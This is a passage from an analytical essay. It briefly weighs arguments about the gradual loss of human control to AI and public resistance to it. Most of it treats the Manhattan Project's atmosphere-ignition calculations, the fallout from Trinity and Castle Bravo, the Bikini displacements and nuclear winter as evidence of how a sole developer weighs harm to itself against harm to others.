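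Outsiders might make the developer bear the harm sooner. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts of slow catastrophe leave out effective resistance, such as strikes, protests and political conflict. They describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. The criticism is mostly fair, although Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance. In her account, this only leads governments to watch them more closely. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps well before it happens. A developer could then lose customers, permits or political support decades before any collapse.

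But Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that resistance would stay effective. A strike has little force against an employer whose machines can do the work, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies depends less on its voters. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the protection against gradual loss of control must come after AI leaves the developer, by managing how society adopts it and making sure people can meet their basic needs. Both are mainly tasks for governments.

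Kasirzadeh recommends a network of agencies that would each watch one sector and share what they learn, as financial regulators do to find risks to the whole banking system. She acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which signals would show that a collapse was near. The agencies would also have to act while people could still put pressure on the developer. If wages follow the path in Kulveit and colleagues' model, that period may include the years when pay is rising and few voters see a reason to interfere.

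## What nuclear weapons programmes did about harm to themselves and to others

The United States was the sole developer of atomic bombs from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. Its physicists had wondered whether a bomb might set fire to the air and kill everyone, themselves included. Its tests also spread radioactive fallout and displaced people who had no say in the programme. If self-interest governs a developer without rivals, that developer should guard closely against a disaster that would kill its own people and do much less about harm to others.

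### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb, which would release energy by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Edward Teller already hoped to use the bomb's heat to start fusion, in which light atoms join and release far more energy. He asked whether the heat might also make nitrogen in the air fuse, in a self-sustaining reaction that would spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan by train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men decided that only further experiments could rule out such a reaction.

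Hans Bethe, the group's expert on fusion, calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said he never thought of it while watching the first test.

The best-known calculation is a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. A fusion fire can spread through air only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss is through X-rays from hot electrons. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating more nitrogen. The three men called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor, which must be below 1 for a fire to spread.

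Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists made the most pessimistic assumptions they could justify, such as that every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic one. The calculated energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as low as about 1.6, which the physicists found uncomfortable, according to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein reproduced in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. But it fell that low only at around 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun and far beyond the reach of any bomb then planned.

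LA-602 still ended by calling further work highly desirable. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Teller had another group repeat the analysis in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge finally measured the fusion of nitrogen and found it less likely than LA-602 had assumed. One of them, Alexander Zucker, recalled that for security reasons nobody had told them directly why the data mattered.

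LA-602 came thirteen months after the first test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has circulated an account in which Enrico Fermi put the risk of igniting the atmosphere as high as 10% and nobody showed that ignition was impossible until after the test. Bethe's recollection contradicts that account. He dated his own calculation to 1942 and remembered Fermi's offer to take bets on the atmosphere as a joke. The programme did go ahead without any measurements, though. Bethe also admitted that in 1942 the group had expected liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to be easy to ignite with an atomic bomb, when in fact it was very difficult. Their judgement about fusion was therefore fallible, although this mistake led them to overestimate the danger of a bomb.

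### Compton's three in a million

In an interview the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. The calculations came out slightly lower. He also told her it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

The story is doubtful. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Later accounts also disagree about the number, and some give one in three million.

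Even if Compton did set this limit, fear for his own life would not explain why. At $10 million per life, avoiding a three-in-a-million chance of death is worth $30 to one person, and nobody would abandon a wartime weapons project for that. For the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, the same risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting any future generations. So the limit makes sense only for someone who cared about other people. *Hell and Reason*, in The Georgia Review, also quotes Compton on "values worth more to me than my own life", which he thought could justify risking death.

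Germany's leaders heard about the same danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end and getting no clear answer. Hitler was not pleased that the earth might become a glowing star under his rule, but he also joked about it. The German project stayed small because its scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

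### The people downwind of Trinity

The first nuclear test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Physicists at Los Alamos had warned that it would throw up radioactive dust. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had soldiers and vehicles ready to evacuate nearby settlements, but he would not warn the residents because the bomb was secret. Afterwards the Army told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded.

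Fallout from the Trinity test drifted mainly north-east, over ranches and small towns where people drank rainwater from cisterns and milk from their own animals. Army monitors found high radiation readings about twenty miles away but evacuated nobody. Five days later Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, advised Groves to hold any similar test at a site with no one living within 150 miles. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020 that the fallout had caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid, though their figures are very uncertain.

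The people downwind of the Trinity test were American citizens, so if the state counts as one developer, their illnesses were harm to the developer itself. But the officials who chose the site did not live there. In 1990, Congress set up payments for people who had lived downwind of later tests in Nevada, but it did not extend them to those downwind of Trinity until July 2025, eighty years after the explosion.

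Wartime pressure explains part of this. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the project put speed ahead of safety partly because the American government did not know how far Germany had got. But Germany surrendered ten weeks before Trinity, and by then the hurry came from the war with Japan and President Truman's coming meeting with Stalin.

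### Bikini during the monopoly

The tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946 are a better guide to what a sole developer does, because the war was over and no other country had a bomb. The US Navy wanted to see what atomic explosions would do to ships.

Before the tests, the Nobel prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that an underwater explosion might start fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought the case for taking even a tiny risk of so great a disaster was weak. He also feared the public would turn against science if it later learned that scientists had been careless. Los Alamos forwarded his letter to Groves. That month, Bethe publicly explained why neither air nor water could explode.

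In the same month, March 1946, the Navy moved Bikini's 167 inhabitants to Rongerik, another Marshall Islands atoll. An American commodore had asked them to leave temporarily for the good of mankind, and they had agreed, though it is hard to see how they could have refused a government that had just conquered the islands. The Navy also moved the people of three other atolls, including Rongelap, for the duration of the tests. The moves protected all of them from the explosions, but Rongerik had too little food, and by early 1948 the Bikinians were close to starving. The Navy moved them again, eventually to Kili, an island without the kind of sheltered lagoon they had always fished in. Some families returned to Bikini in the 1970s, but the American government removed them in 1978 because they were absorbing too much radioactive caesium from local food.

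Both dangers got attention that spring, but the islanders needed years of food and housing, while a few physicists could deal with Bridgman's letter at their desks. The Navy largely stopped looking after the islanders once they were out of range.

Los Alamos went on studying larger hazards. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) estimated how many bombs it would take to contaminate the air of the whole planet, which would have endangered every American. Another Los Alamos study by Reines, *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, reviewed fallout to judge whether tests were feasible, given their possible effect on "American lives, well-being, and property". Tests in the Marshall Islands put few Americans and little American property at risk.

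### Castle Bravo

By 1954 the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, and both superpowers were developing hydrogen bombs. On 1 March, the United States exploded a device at Bikini in a test called Castle Bravo. The expected yield was 4 to 6 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15 megatons. The designers had thought that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but it broke apart and produced extra fusion fuel.

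Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield as closely as they could, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had deliberately exaggerated the danger in LA-602. An error of this size is therefore less alarming than it looks beside LA-602's smallest safety factor of 1.6.

The night before the test, forecasters reported that the winds had become less favourable, but the commanders went ahead. Radioactive coral dust fell on 82 people from Rongelap, more than 150 people on Utirik, 28 American servicemen at a weather station on Rongerik, and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Many of the Rongelap people suffered burns and lost hair. American forces evacuated the servicemen the next day and the Rongelap people the day after. One of the fishermen died that September. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, fish prices in Japan halved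 overnight, and police ordered the destruction of a thousand tons of fish that had been mixed with the boat's catch.

The Navy moved the people of Rongelap away before it tested two bombs of about 23 kilotons each in 1946, but left them at home in 1954 when it tested one that it expected to be over 200 times as powerful. A ship and a few days' supplies would have been enough to move them, so the programme neglected a cheap precaution that it had taken before.

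The United States paid Japan $2 million in 1955, without admitting liability. For the Marshall Islanders, a settlement that took effect in 1986 provided a $150 million fund and closed the American courts to further claims. In 2001, the tribunal that administered the compensation awarded the people of Bikini $563 million, but it had so little money left that it paid them less than half of one percent of the award. They have also received money from separate trust funds. Victims of a bankrupt company can also be left with an award that is mostly unpaid, but here the government responsible could have paid and had limited its own liability by treaty.

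### A first strike that destroys the attacker

Fear of retaliation can deter a nuclear attacker, but this is not strictly self-deterrence, because retaliation depends on the victim. In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues described a danger they named nuclear winter, which would harm the attacker even if the victim never fired back. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, where no rain could wash it out, and block sunlight for months. Temperatures on land would fall far enough to destroy harvests across much of the world.

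In an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1983–84, Sagan suggested, very roughly, that between 500 and 2,000 warheads might be enough to cause a nuclear winter. A first strike meant to destroy the other superpower's missiles would need more than that, so the attacker would also be killing its own population. A worse outcome makes restraint more attractive, as in the nuclear stand-off that Tan contrasts with AI races.

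The climate scientists Alan Robock and Owen Brian Toon revived the argument in 2012, calling it "self-assured destruction". They calculated that the United States and Russia could still cause a nuclear winter after the arms cuts planned at the time. Even a war in which India and Pakistan each used 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs could lower temperatures and shorten growing seasons around the world for years.

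Other scientists have disputed both sets of results. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that took better account of the oceans' heat. They found much milder cooling and concluded that the most apocalyptic claims were very improbable. In 2018, a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that little soot would rise high enough to affect the climate for long. Robock and Toon replied that the team had modelled a thinly built suburb with too little to burn. The scientists disagree mainly about how much material would burn and how high the smoke would rise, neither of which anyone can test on a real city.

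A milder winter would also spread the harm very unevenly. In 2022, a group that included Robock and Toon estimated that the smaller Indian-Pakistani war could leave 255 million people without food. Many of them would live in countries that had no part in the war. A rich food exporter could keep its grain at home and feed less of it to livestock. A limited war elsewhere, or even one it started, might then be a partial catastrophe that it could survive fairly comfortably.

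Sagan saw that if disaster begins at some number of warheads, a state could plan an attack just below that number. The victim might hesitate to retaliate because its own bombs would push the total above it. The attack could still kill tens of millions of people. More accurate weapons with smaller yields, aimed away from cities, would make such an attack easier.

Uncertainty about the threshold limits this temptation. If an attacker thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, and will accept a 10% risk of crossing it, it must stop at 650. If scientists then established that the threshold was 1,000, this better knowledge of the danger to itself would let the attacker fire 999 warheads and do more harm to others.

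There is little sign that the theory of nuclear winter changed American war plans. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that it strengthened the case for missile defence and the existing policy of deterrence. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the findings spurred him and others to act, but he presented this as a matter of honour and morality as well as survival. Both countries then made deep cuts to their arsenals, but the end of the Cold War alone could explain them.

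### How far fear for oneself explains the record

The contrast between ignition and fallout fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence that self-preservation was the motive. Someone who cares only about their own life and someone who cares about all humanity would both check whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The check also took little effort and no one delayed Trinity for it, so the episode does not show what the programme would have given up to avoid a risk that its physicists considered real.

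The fallout cases are more informative because selfish and altruistic developers should behave differently in them. At Rongelap in 1954, the programme could easily have protected outsiders but did not. Indifference could explain this, but so could error, since the planners underestimated both the bomb's yield and the spread of the fallout, and also left 28 of their own servicemen in its path. The order of the rescues suggests that both indifference and error contributed.

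How much a programme protects people may depend as much on secrecy as on who would suffer. Reporters and foreign observers watched the 1946 tests, and the Navy moved the inhabitants of four atolls in advance. Trinity and Bravo were secret, and nobody was evacuated beforehand. The *Lucky Dragon* carried evidence of Bravo back to a Japanese port, where the American government could not control the news, and the protests that followed helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. Competition with the Soviet Union could also explain why the islanders got more protection in 1946 than in 1954, in which case a monopoly may protect outsiders more than the prediction allows. There are too few cases to separate the effects of secrecy and competition.

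The United States also did not use its monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, though some officials and public figures urged it to and no one could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. CERN Courier describes how Winston Churchill and James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, wanted the political advantage of a monopoly on the bomb. The United States held back partly because it feared a Soviet invasion of Western Europe and had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. But many Americans, including Truman, also found the idea of starting such a war abhorrent, and a model in which the developer counts only its own losses leaves that out.
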